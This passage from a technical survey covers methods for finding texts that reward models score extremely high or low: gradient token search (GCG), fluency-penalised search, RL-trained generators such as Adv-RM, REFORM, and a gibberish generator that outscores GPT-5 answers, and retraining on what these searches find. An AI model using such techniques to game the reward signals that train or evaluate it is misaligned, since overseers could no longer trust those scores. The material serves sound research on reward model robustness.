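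Each iteration begins by writing every token in the response as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the right embedding, so the lookup becomes an ordinary multiplication, which has a gradient. A single backward pass through the reward model then gives a number $g_{i,v}$ for every position $i$ and every token $v$. Replacing token $a$ at position $i$ with token $b$ should change the score by about

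$$\Delta r \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

For a 20-token response and Gemma's vocabulary, this gives predictions for about five million possible swaps at once.

The predictions are rough because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position. It picks swaps from the shortlist at random, scores each resulting response with the reward model, and continues from the best. For example, if the gradient predicts gains of 4 and 2 points from two swaps, but the actual gains are 1 and 3, GCG would keep the second swap.

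*Talking Nonsense* (2024), which uses GCG on language models, shortlists 256 tokens per position, tries 256 swaps per iteration and runs for 1,000 iterations. With a reward model, the same settings would require scoring 256,000 responses, about as many as it takes to rank Gemma's vocabulary for one prompt. The paper's version of GCG replaces the current text with the best candidate even if that candidate is worse, so it makes sense to save the best text found so far.

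*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how good the shortlist is, using features inside a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model. Features are directions in the model's internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable topic or word. Among the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom. The tokens near the top still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because a few of them helped a lot. The gradient also badly underestimated some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. If the same is true of reward models, GCG could be slow to find a bonus for formatting.

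There is some direct evidence that gradients help raise reward scores. In *∇-Reasoner*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used them to propose changes to a language model's answers to math problems. When the gradient led to a different token, the response that continued from it scored higher 60–71% of the time, depending on the model. When they drew eight new responses instead, a new one beat the best so far about 34% of the time.

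To find the lowest-scoring response, the search shortlists the tokens with the most negative predictions and keeps the candidate with the lowest score. The searches for the highest and lowest scores can share gradients in the first iteration, but their texts differ after one swap, so the low end needs a separate search. Worst-of-n, by contrast, can reuse the samples drawn for best-of-n.

### What the search found in a small reward model

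Christian and colleagues used GCG on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based reward model that had ranked "LOVE" first among single tokens. They minimized the squared difference between the score and a target. If the target is out of reach, this amounts to maximizing or minimizing the score. GCG only swaps tokens, so each result has as many tokens as its starting text. They also used published changes to the algorithm, which they found especially important for texts of two to five tokens, where the original tends to cycle through the same sequences.

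With two or three tokens and the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the search found "LIFE" after a double asterisk, scoring 9.45, and "LOVE" between two double asterisks, scoring 9.05. Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, the formatting notation chat models commonly use. "LOVE" alone had scored 4.56, so adding the asterisks raised its score by about 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means odds of nearly 90 to 1, but it's hard to believe that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. Perhaps bold text was common in the well-organized answers that annotators chose, and the reward model learned to score the markers themselves highly. Ranking single tokens couldn't have revealed this, because the bonus depends on combining the marker with a word.

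For the "worst" prompt, the highest-scoring short answers were "regret" and "despair", each with a bold marker. The lowest-scoring answers to all three prompts were mostly code fragments, with scores down to −12.6, but some were about sexual violence or Jews. "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers for both "greatest" and "worst", as names of other groups had in the one-token lists.

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues dropped the words "in one word" from the question and used starting texts of about twenty tokens.

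| Question and direction | Starting text | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best thing, highest | a row of x's | `Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!` | 9.68 |
| Best thing, highest | sentences saying that there is no objective answer | an altered version of those sentences, with bold markers, congratulations and "bespoke bliss" | 9.34 |
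| Worst thing, highest | a row of x's | `PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!` | 7.52 |
| Best thing, lowest | a row of x's | angle brackets and names from computer code | −16.97 |
| Best thing, lowest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder" and other top-scoring single tokens | angle brackets and names from computer code | −16.25 |

The highest-scoring texts are ungrammatical but clearly about the question. They combine pleasant words, bold markers and friendliness, and one includes a claim to be the winner. Emoji are also common. Remarks that the question is subjective score well for both prompts, especially the "worst" one. Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward model may avoid negative content in general, even when the user asks for it.

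The search probably combines several things the reward model scores highly because each adds to the total. Thompson and colleagues saw this with a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". Their search found combinations such as "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", which activated the neuron strongly though hardly anyone would write them. They measured how much each token in a text contributes by replacing it with 32 alternatives, one at a time, and recording how far the activation fell. The same test on a high-scoring response would help separate the effect of "Love" from that of "Cheers friend!".

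The lowest-scoring texts are less informative. For the "worst" prompt, they were again strings of code, scoring about −16, and included some of the same fragments. As with single tokens, code probably scores low because it isn't an answer, so these texts reveal little about how the reward model ranks bad answers that someone might write.

### How much depends on the starting text

The two highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" are 0.34 points apart, so the reward model predicts that about 59% of people would prefer the first. But the answers have little in common, and the second still contains "best thing ever. It" from the starting text that GCG improved.

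This happens because GCG can get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single token swap improves even though much better texts exist. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a word made of two tokens. Replacing both tokens at once could produce a better word, but replacing only one may produce nonsense, so the search never reaches the second swap.

GCG's results depend on the starting text and also on chance, because it tries swaps at random. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same start for each of 50 hard features. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the highest activation the feature reached in a large dataset. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Thompson and colleagues ran a related search on the "for example" neuron from 60 different random starts, and the highest activation in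 each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

With only one result for each starting text, the difference between 9.68 and 9.34 could easily be chance. Both are scores that at least one text reaches, not the highest the reward model can give. Other methods may reach much higher scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to produce gibberish that outscored good answers.

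Features that turn up from several unrelated starting texts are safer to rely on. The bold markers are one such feature, because the search added them both to the row of x's and to the sentences about subjectivity, which had none. The remark about subjectivity in the second answer to the "best" prompt is weak evidence, because Christian and colleagues included it in the starting text. For the "worst" prompt, though, the search reached "Never measurable, debated" from a row of x's. When the search aimed for low scores, even a string of the reward model's highest-scoring words turned into code.

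Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT, a method that makes the search depend less on luck. It first builds several starting texts by adding likely tokens and keeping the most promising results. It then improves these in separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. It also combines candidate tokens chosen using the gradient with tokens that are likely under the language model. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features, even though GCG had six attempts at each. The method isn't specific to features inside a language model, so it could be worth trying on reward scores.

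### Adding a penalty for unnatural text

Many of these texts are hard to interpret because the search had no reason to keep them readable. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. Applied to a reward score, their objective becomes

$$J_\lambda(y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$, and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The average that $\lambda$ multiplies is the cross-entropy, and its exponential is the perplexity. Both are lower for more predictable text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of score the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. Plain GCG is the case $\lambda = 0$.

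In a large collection of ordinary text, the cross-entropy of 12-token passages averaged 3.7 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider anything below about 6 nats, a perplexity of roughly 400, normal.

The right weight depends on the feature and the reader, so the Evolutionary Prompt Optimization algorithm uses eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10. It keeps one text for each weight, makes 32 variants of each text by gradient-guided swaps, and picks the best of all 256 variants for each weight. Every 30 iterations, it discards all but one of the texts to escape local optima. This produces a trade-off curve of the highest activation found at each level of fluency.

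One of their examples is a search for texts that make a 12-billion-parameter language model most likely to write "dog" next, with "dog" itself banned from the text. The second column gives the model's raw score for "dog", before conversion to probabilities, minus its score for the most likely alternative. The last column, calculated from the other numbers, gives the weights at which each text would rank first among these five.

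| Text | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | −1.58 | 72 | above 10.9 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 91 | 2.8 to 10.9 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 208 | 0.38 to 2.8 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
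| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 18,840 | below 0.05 |

The middle of the table is more informative than either end. "Canine" appears while the perplexity is still in the normal range and accounts for much of the gain, and the code that follows adds fairly little. A reader who saw only the first text might conclude that animals in general make "dog" likely, and the last text looks like an accident. If someone published only one text, their choice of $\lambda$ would determine which of these impressions readers got.

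The same is true of a reward model, so the curve of score against fluency is a better result to report than any single text. The curve should combine the best texts from many starts, because individual runs vary. Across the 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, the highest activation at a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6, so a researcher who did only one run could easily conclude that no readable text activates the neuron.

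### Choosing the weight and checking the result

For reward models, there is a principled way to choose $\lambda$. Taking logarithms in the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and multiplying by $\beta$, gives

$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. If the language model in the penalty is also the base model, the rest is exactly $J_\lambda$ with $\lambda = n\beta$. For 20-token responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the text with the highest $J_\lambda$ at $\lambda = 2$ is the response of that length that an ideally trained policy would write most often. Smaller weights correspond to a weaker KL penalty in training. (The most likely response can still be rare, and need not resemble a typical one.)

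Wang and colleagues use almost the same objective, maximizing $\lambda r(x,y) + \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Their $\lambda$ multiplies the score instead of the penalty, so a larger value gives fluency less weight. They include the second term for the same reason developers use a KL penalty in training. They also prove that adding the right amount of random noise to each gradient step would produce samples from the ideal policy instead of its most likely response. But the proof treats text as if it were continuous.

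They wanted better answers rather than an understanding of the reward model. As a further precaution, they kept only the first token of each optimized text, let the language model write the rest, and accepted the change only if the new response scored higher. On 500 math problems, this method was slightly more accurate than best-of-8 for all three language models they tested, for example 80.4% compared with 77.8% for one of them. So following the gradient of a reward score can improve real quality, at least if the search stays close to what the language model would write.

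The penalty needs some care in practice:

- The language model that measures fluency must have the same vocabulary as the reward model. Otherwise the gradients of the two terms refer to different tokens.
- In a search for the lowest score, only the score changes sign. Reversing the whole objective would reward the search for finding gibberish.
- Because the penalty is an average, it can miss a single strange token. In an otherwise typical 12-token text, a token with a probability of about one in three million raises the average from 3.7 to only about 4.6 nats.
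- Very low cross-entropy isn't necessarily good either. *ContextBench* (2025), which extends the method of Thompson and colleagues, warns that it can indicate simple repetition.

It is also unclear how much the penalty helps people interpret the results. Cardoso and colleagues added it to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and higher weights made it harder to reach high activations. Three raters then judged how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A weight of 1 made no significant difference to their ratings. Texts with higher activations were usually easier to interpret, even without a penalty.

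This may not carry over to reward models. A feature like the ones they studied usually responds to one thing, so a text that activates it strongly tends to contain that thing. But a search can raise a reward score in many unrelated ways, including some that only work in gibberish. So fluency should matter more for reward models, though nobody seems to have tested this with human raters.

Gradient search may have no advantage over sampling if only ordinary text matters. Thompson and colleagues compared their search with a scan of 100 million tokens of existing text, using random directions in a language model's internal activity as targets. The search reached higher values with no limit on cross-entropy, but the scan did slightly better when they limited the search to texts with cross-entropy below 6 nats. For a reward model, best-of-n sampling takes the place of the scan, so its highest-scoring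 samples belong on the same plot of score against fluency as the search results.

No one seems to have published a curve of this kind for a reward model yet. Christian and colleagues optimized only the score, so their 9.68 is a single point near the gibberish end. A full curve would show how much of that score a sentence someone might write could reach, and whether such a sentence would still contain the bold markers.

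## Training or steering a generator toward extreme scores

A third kind of search changes how a language model writes instead of editing a finished response. Researchers can train the model by reinforcement learning until it writes text with extreme scores, or leave its weights unchanged and use the score to choose among its likely next tokens. Neither approach needs gradients through the reward model, so both would work on a reward model that outsiders can only query. A trained generator also keeps producing extreme texts, including for prompts outside its training data, while gradient search produces one text per run and has to start again for every prompt.

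The training is ordinary policy training with a different aim. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the generator writes several responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the scores in the group. If four responses score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the tokens in the last response more likely and those in the first less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any offset that belongs to the prompt, and reversing the sign of the scores turns the search toward the low end.

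Because the search resembles real training, its results are more relevant to what a deployed policy might learn to write. Their relevance depends on the KL penalty, which some of these searches weaken or remove.

### Summaries that got worse and a reversed sign

In an early example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far training could raise the score before the reward model's evaluations stopped being useful, they trained several policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the score and the labelers' preferences were anti-correlated.

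The most heavily trained policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the original. That averages more than 5 nats per token over 48 tokens, so a typical token was at least 180 times as likely as before. Best-of-n would need around $10^{109}$ samples to reach the same divergence.

Tests on ordinary summaries showed little sign of this. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest of Stiennon and colleagues' later reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, though, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest policy's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

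A year earlier, a coding mistake had produced an example from the other end of the scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations.

The policy was supposed to maximize the score minus the usual KL penalty, but a bug reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, this would usually produce incoherent text. Reversing the whole objective rewards the policy for moving away from natural language as well as for scoring badly. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals presumably cancelled for that term. The policy then minimized the score while still being penalized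 for unnatural text, so its output stayed fluent. Training had become a search for the lowest-scoring natural text, and the optimal policy for this objective is the usual one with $\exp(-r/\beta)$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$.

The policy learned to write sexually explicit continuations, which labelers had rated very low. The labels combined happiness and a separate rule about content in one score, and the lowest scores reflected the content rule. Someone who knew only that the reward model measured happiness might have expected the lowest-scoring texts to express grief or despair.

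### When the reward model is right about the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues also trained policies to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each. These policies mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers nevertheless preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

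Copying makes it easy to be accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each of two datasets, 26 and 29 of the trained policies' summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 in each dataset for GPT-2 without that training. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers also used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the labelers' preferences did not always match its own.

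A pattern that a generator repeats to get high scores isn't necessarily an error in the reward model. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the reward model had learned what the labelers chose, but those choices differed from what the researchers wanted. New human judgments of the high-scoring texts can help distinguish the reward model's errors from the labelers' own preferences. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers disliked the summaries from the over-trained generator, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labelers liked the copied ones.

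Ziegler and colleagues also measured how close training gets to the true extreme. On an artificial task with a known reward, they estimated the best possible average score at a given KL divergence by sampling many continuations and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the policies scored well below that optimum, though longer training largely closed the gap. The score of a generator's best text is therefore only a lower bound on the highest possible score, as it is for gradient search.

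They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which matters when comparing generators. They therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the policy was too far from the base model and lowering it when the policy was too close. Training generators to several target divergences in this way could give a series of texts from natural to strange, much like the curve of score against fluency.

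### Looking for texts on which reward models disagree

Raising the score with reinforcement learning doesn't reliably expose a reward model's errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. It produced failures on fewer than 3% of prompts under a strict test, which counted a response as a failure only if the target reward model scored it above average and a "gold" reward model scored it very low.

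Their own method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to steer the search toward bad text. They rescale both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then train a generator on

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score, $r_2$ is the second model's, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt. Any response that falls below this threshold gets a much lower reward. After training, they keep only responses that pass the threshold and for which the weighted difference is unusually large.

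They chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12, so the second model's score counts for far more than the target's. With $\lambda = 10$, a response scoring 0.5 on the target and −4 on the second model gets a reward of 40.5, while one scoring 3 and 1 gets −7. Adv-RM therefore mainly favors text that the second model scores extremely low and the target still scores above average. The responses it finds show where the two models disagree strongly, and they may look quite different from the target's highest-scoring responses.

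On synthetic data, the generator passed the strict test on 93% of training prompts. Weighting the two scores equally reduced this to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero. Without the threshold, the generator could presumably earn a high reward by writing text that both models scored badly.

They then attacked three large public reward models. An attack succeeded when the reward model scored the generated response higher than its comparison response but a judge preferred the comparison response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

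| Target reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For comparison, people counted a success for the over-trained policies only 18–24% of the time. The low figure from Llama 405B is hard to interpret. Bukharin and colleagues warn that a language model judge may misjudge the same texts as the target reward model, which seems especially plausible here because both are Llama models. They also required the judge to give the same answer when the order of the two responses was swapped.

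Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model could give high scores to long responses with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model could give them to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model worked weakly on the two Nemotron models, but attacks on either Nemotron model didn't work on the other. This suggests that the generator found faults specific to each reward model more than shared ones.

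The second reward model also limits which flaws the search can find. If both models overrate the same flaw, the generator is not rewarded for producing it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The search could therefore miss some of the most important biases, such as a preference for length that most annotators share.

Disagreement is a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. In the synthetic experiment, its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 for responses from the starting model, but −0.70 for responses from the adversarial generator, where disagreement was much larger. A very large disagreement is therefore worth taking seriously, but little can be concluded from a small one.

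### Choosing one token at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, don't need a second reward model to tell good text from bad. They start with a policy that already writes the right kind of response and use the score to steer it toward a mistake. Their method, REFORM, looks for two kinds of error:

- To find good responses with low scores, it starts with a policy that follows the preferences in the data. At each step, it considers only the policy's most likely next tokens and favors the ones that lower the score.
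- To find bad responses with high scores, it starts with a policy trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed. It then favors the tokens that raise the score.

In both cases, the choice also favors tokens that are probable under the policy, which keeps the text readable. With ten candidates per token, a 100-token response takes a thousand passes through the reward model. That is a lot of computation for one text, but it requires no gradients or reinforcement learning.

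The method relies on scores for unfinished responses, and these scores can be unreliable. But errors in them mostly waste effort, because Pathmanathan and Huang judge each response by its score once it is finished. They count a good response as a failure only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad response only if it scores above the original chosen response.

The tests used reward models trained on two collections of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the altered responses were still good or bad as intended. Random edits and a language model prompted with a list of attributes found plenty of bad responses with high scores, and REFORM did about as well. Those alternatives mostly failed to find good responses with low scores, and REFORM did clearly better. A reward model that underrates good answers trains a policy to avoid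 them, but this problem is easy to neglect because overrated text attracts more attention.

REFORM doesn't fully search either end of the scale. It considers only likely tokens at each step, which excludes most strange texts, and its greedy choices can miss a response whose score changes only after several tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang stress that REFORM finds failures without explaining them, so someone still has to work out which attribute changed the score.

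### Training a generator to write gibberish

Adv-RM and REFORM both stay close to readable text. An ordinary language model almost never writes gibberish, so reinforcement learning rarely has any to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their generator write a normal response, replace each token with another according to a fixed mapping, and give the result to the reward model to score as text. They then train the generator on that score, with no KL penalty. Because the mapping stays the same, the generator gradually learns which of its own tokens produce high-scoring nonsense.

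The experiments used two mappings from the generator's tokens to the reward model's. In the first, the two models have different vocabularies, and each of the generator's token numbers is looked up in the reward model's vocabulary. In the second, the models share a vocabulary, which is shuffled at random except for certain control tokens. Both mappings keep the generator's ability to produce varied sequences while moving the base distribution far from language.

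The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then tested it by having it write eight responses to each of 100 other prompts. They compared the scores of these responses with those of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. They repeated the experiment with a reward model based on Qwen.

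| Responses | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Different vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random shuffle | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the shuffled responses' 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one in their favor. The random tokens score badly, so being gibberish isn't enough to earn a high score. The mapping alone doesn't explain the result either, because before training the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 and only about 1% scored above GPT-5's answer.

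The texts consist largely of repeated fragments from several languages, programming terms and scattered punctuation. Some of this may reflect the mapping as much as the reward model. When the vocabularies differ, every token number beyond the end of the reward model's vocabulary becomes that vocabulary's last entry, and an example from this setting repeats one control marker many times. The shuffle also did better than the other mapping on the Llama-based model but worse on the Qwen-based one. Comparing results from several mappings would help show which fragments matter to the reward model.

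A generator can produce many texts with little variety. For the Llama-based model with a shuffled vocabulary, the highest and lowest scores among eight responses to a prompt differed by only 1.8 points on average, though the scores were far above any that ordinary text received. A gap this small would be expected if training had settled on a narrow family of texts. Eight hundred such responses may be evidence of only one weakness, although they do show that it can be exploited across many prompts.

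### How the score depends on length

Zhang and colleagues also cut these responses off at multiples of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version, using the generator with a different vocabulary and the Llama-based target. The shortest versions had negative average scores. Longer ones scored modestly above zero, but even at 1,792 tokens the average was only about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average was more than 30.

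They take this to mean that the high score appears only when the sequence is long enough. However, keeping the last 256 tokens both lengthens the text and adds whatever those tokens contain. Scoring those tokens alone, or moving them to the beginning, would help separate the effect of length from that of content. The low scores of shorter pieces are also unsurprising, since training rewarded only complete responses and the maximum length was 2,048 tokens.

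A gradient search over twenty-token responses, like the one Christian and colleagues ran, would miss a weakness that appears only after nearly two thousand tokens. Zhang and colleagues' result also rules out a simple bonus for each repeated fragment, which would have made the score rise steadily. They ran this test for only one mapping and one target, so other high-scoring gibberish might depend on length differently.

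### Retraining on the texts a search found

A search that finds many failures can also supply training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response that had scored above average. They labeled the ordinary response as preferred, without human review, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

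The repaired reward models also made policy training more stable. With real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic experiment, peak policy quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was avoiding later decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Performance peaked at around 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell as more were added, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the texts being too similar to each other. The two rounds also brought total compute to about three times that of ordinary training. The researchers repaired only 8-billion-parameter reward models that they had trained themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same method would fix the three larger public models.

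Pathmanathan and Huang selected the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, reasoning that these pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. For each pair, they generated a failure in each direction, and adding these enlarged the training set by about 10%. They then tested the new REFORM reward models on responses altered with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The models hadn't been trained on these alterations specifically, so this test is more convincing than repeating the original attack.

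On average, the alterations reduced accuracy less than they did for ordinary reward models, though capitalization was an exception. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average robustness improvement of 35–45%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

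Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain their targets and leave this to future work. The successful repairs don't show what retraining those targets would do. In Adv-RM's last attack, one kind of generator stopped finding readable mistakes, but a generator that writes gibberish might still succeed against the repaired model.

### Removing one bias can expose another

Suppose the search shows that a reward model overrates length, and retraining corrects this. Policy training still pushes the policy toward whatever else the reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias shifts optimization pressure to another and real quality doesn't improve.

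A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the base model's responses, and longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy changes the averages as follows, in standard deviations:

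| Score used for training | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.75 | 0 |
| With the length bonus removed | −0.25 | +0.50 |

The reward model already rewarded confidence before the length bonus was removed, but the pull toward long, hedged answers cancelled the effect. Removing the length bonus lets that effect show in the policy's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty similarly made policies overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They used the same Llama-based reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish, subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each setting. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a benchmark of only such questions wouldn't have shown the damage.

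They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a real correction from a substitution or from an overcorrection that lowers quality. This holds even with perfect quality ratings, because the policy may move to responses outside the test set. Measuring the optimized policy's responses, and tracking other attributes as well as the corrected one, is enough to distinguish these outcomes.

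This is a serious concern for retraining on extreme texts, but the evidence is indirect because a length penalty changes the score by a fixed rule, whereas retraining can change how the reward model treats many attributes at once. Bukharin and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired reward models, and independent judges found that quality held up for longer. In the synthetic experiment, response length also didn't increase much. These checks make a large overall loss of quality unlikely, but they don't separately measure confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy.

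Repeating the search after each repair offers some protection, since a newly exposed bias may appear in the next batch of texts. Adv-RM would find such a bias only if the second reward model gave low scores to the texts that showed it. If both reward models had learned a bias toward confident answers from similar annotators, that bias could remain after every round.

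## Turning high- and low-scoring texts into stated preferences that can be tested

No matter how many texts a search finds, reading them isn't enough to tell which of their attributes the reward model rewards.

A language model can read high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt and name attributes that seem to separate them. Another language model then edits responses to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both versions. If the attribute raises the score, the version that has it should score higher on average, including on prompts that weren't used to identify the attribute.

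### Editing one response at a time

Jiang and colleagues use edits to explain a single comparison between two responses. They use a preset list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the response around them, making the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring one better. The reward model then compares each edited version with the other, unedited response.

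In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend above a vague suggestion to read a book. An edit that replaces "bonding types" with "some things" makes the advice less helpful, but it still scores higher than the suggestion. An edit that tells the student to copy from the friend makes the advice score lower than the suggestion. The researchers call an edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual.

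Counting how often changing each attribute reverses the preference over many comparisons gives a rough measure of what the reward model is sensitive to. But the count also depends on how close the scores were originally. An edit that lowers a text's score by two points reverses a one-point lead but not a three-point lead. A fixed list of attributes also can't reveal preferences about attributes that aren't on the list.

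### Measuring one attribute across many responses

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure the change in score itself and allow any attribute that someone can describe in words and check for in a text. They use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. The bias strength of an attribute $A$ is the average score difference:

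$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big]$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and pairs of responses, where $y_{A=1}$ has the attribute and $y_{A=0}$ doesn't. If the score differences for three pairs are 2, 1 and −0.6 points, the bias strength is 0.8. Both versions in a pair answer the same prompt, so any score offset for that prompt cancels.

One could instead sample many responses and compare the average scores of those with and without the attribute. Wang and colleagues also define this measure but don't use it, because rare attributes seldom appear in a sample. The difference in averages would also include the effects of anything that usually accompanies the attribute.

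A reward model should score correct answers higher, so a positive bias strength isn't necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues therefore also have an independent judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the two versions of each response. $J(A)$ is the share of comparisons won by the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. They call an attribute a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that it raises the score but the judge more often prefers the version without it.

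### How the search works

They tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that gave high scores to Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. They described 20 topics, such as requests for how-to guides, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open language models then answered the prompts, so the initial texts came from ordinary sampling, as in best-of-n.

Wang and colleagues showed a language model several responses to the same prompt, with their scores reversed, and had it propose attributes. It therefore looked for features of responses that seemed to have scored badly but had actually scored well. They also didn't mention reward models to it, because it might have listed biases it had read about instead.

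This produced up to 64 candidates per topic. The search then repeated three steps:

1. It measured the bias strength and the judge's win rate for each candidate on a small batch of prompts.
2. It discarded the weakest candidates and kept about 16 of those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both criteria.
3. It asked a language model for four variations on each survivor.

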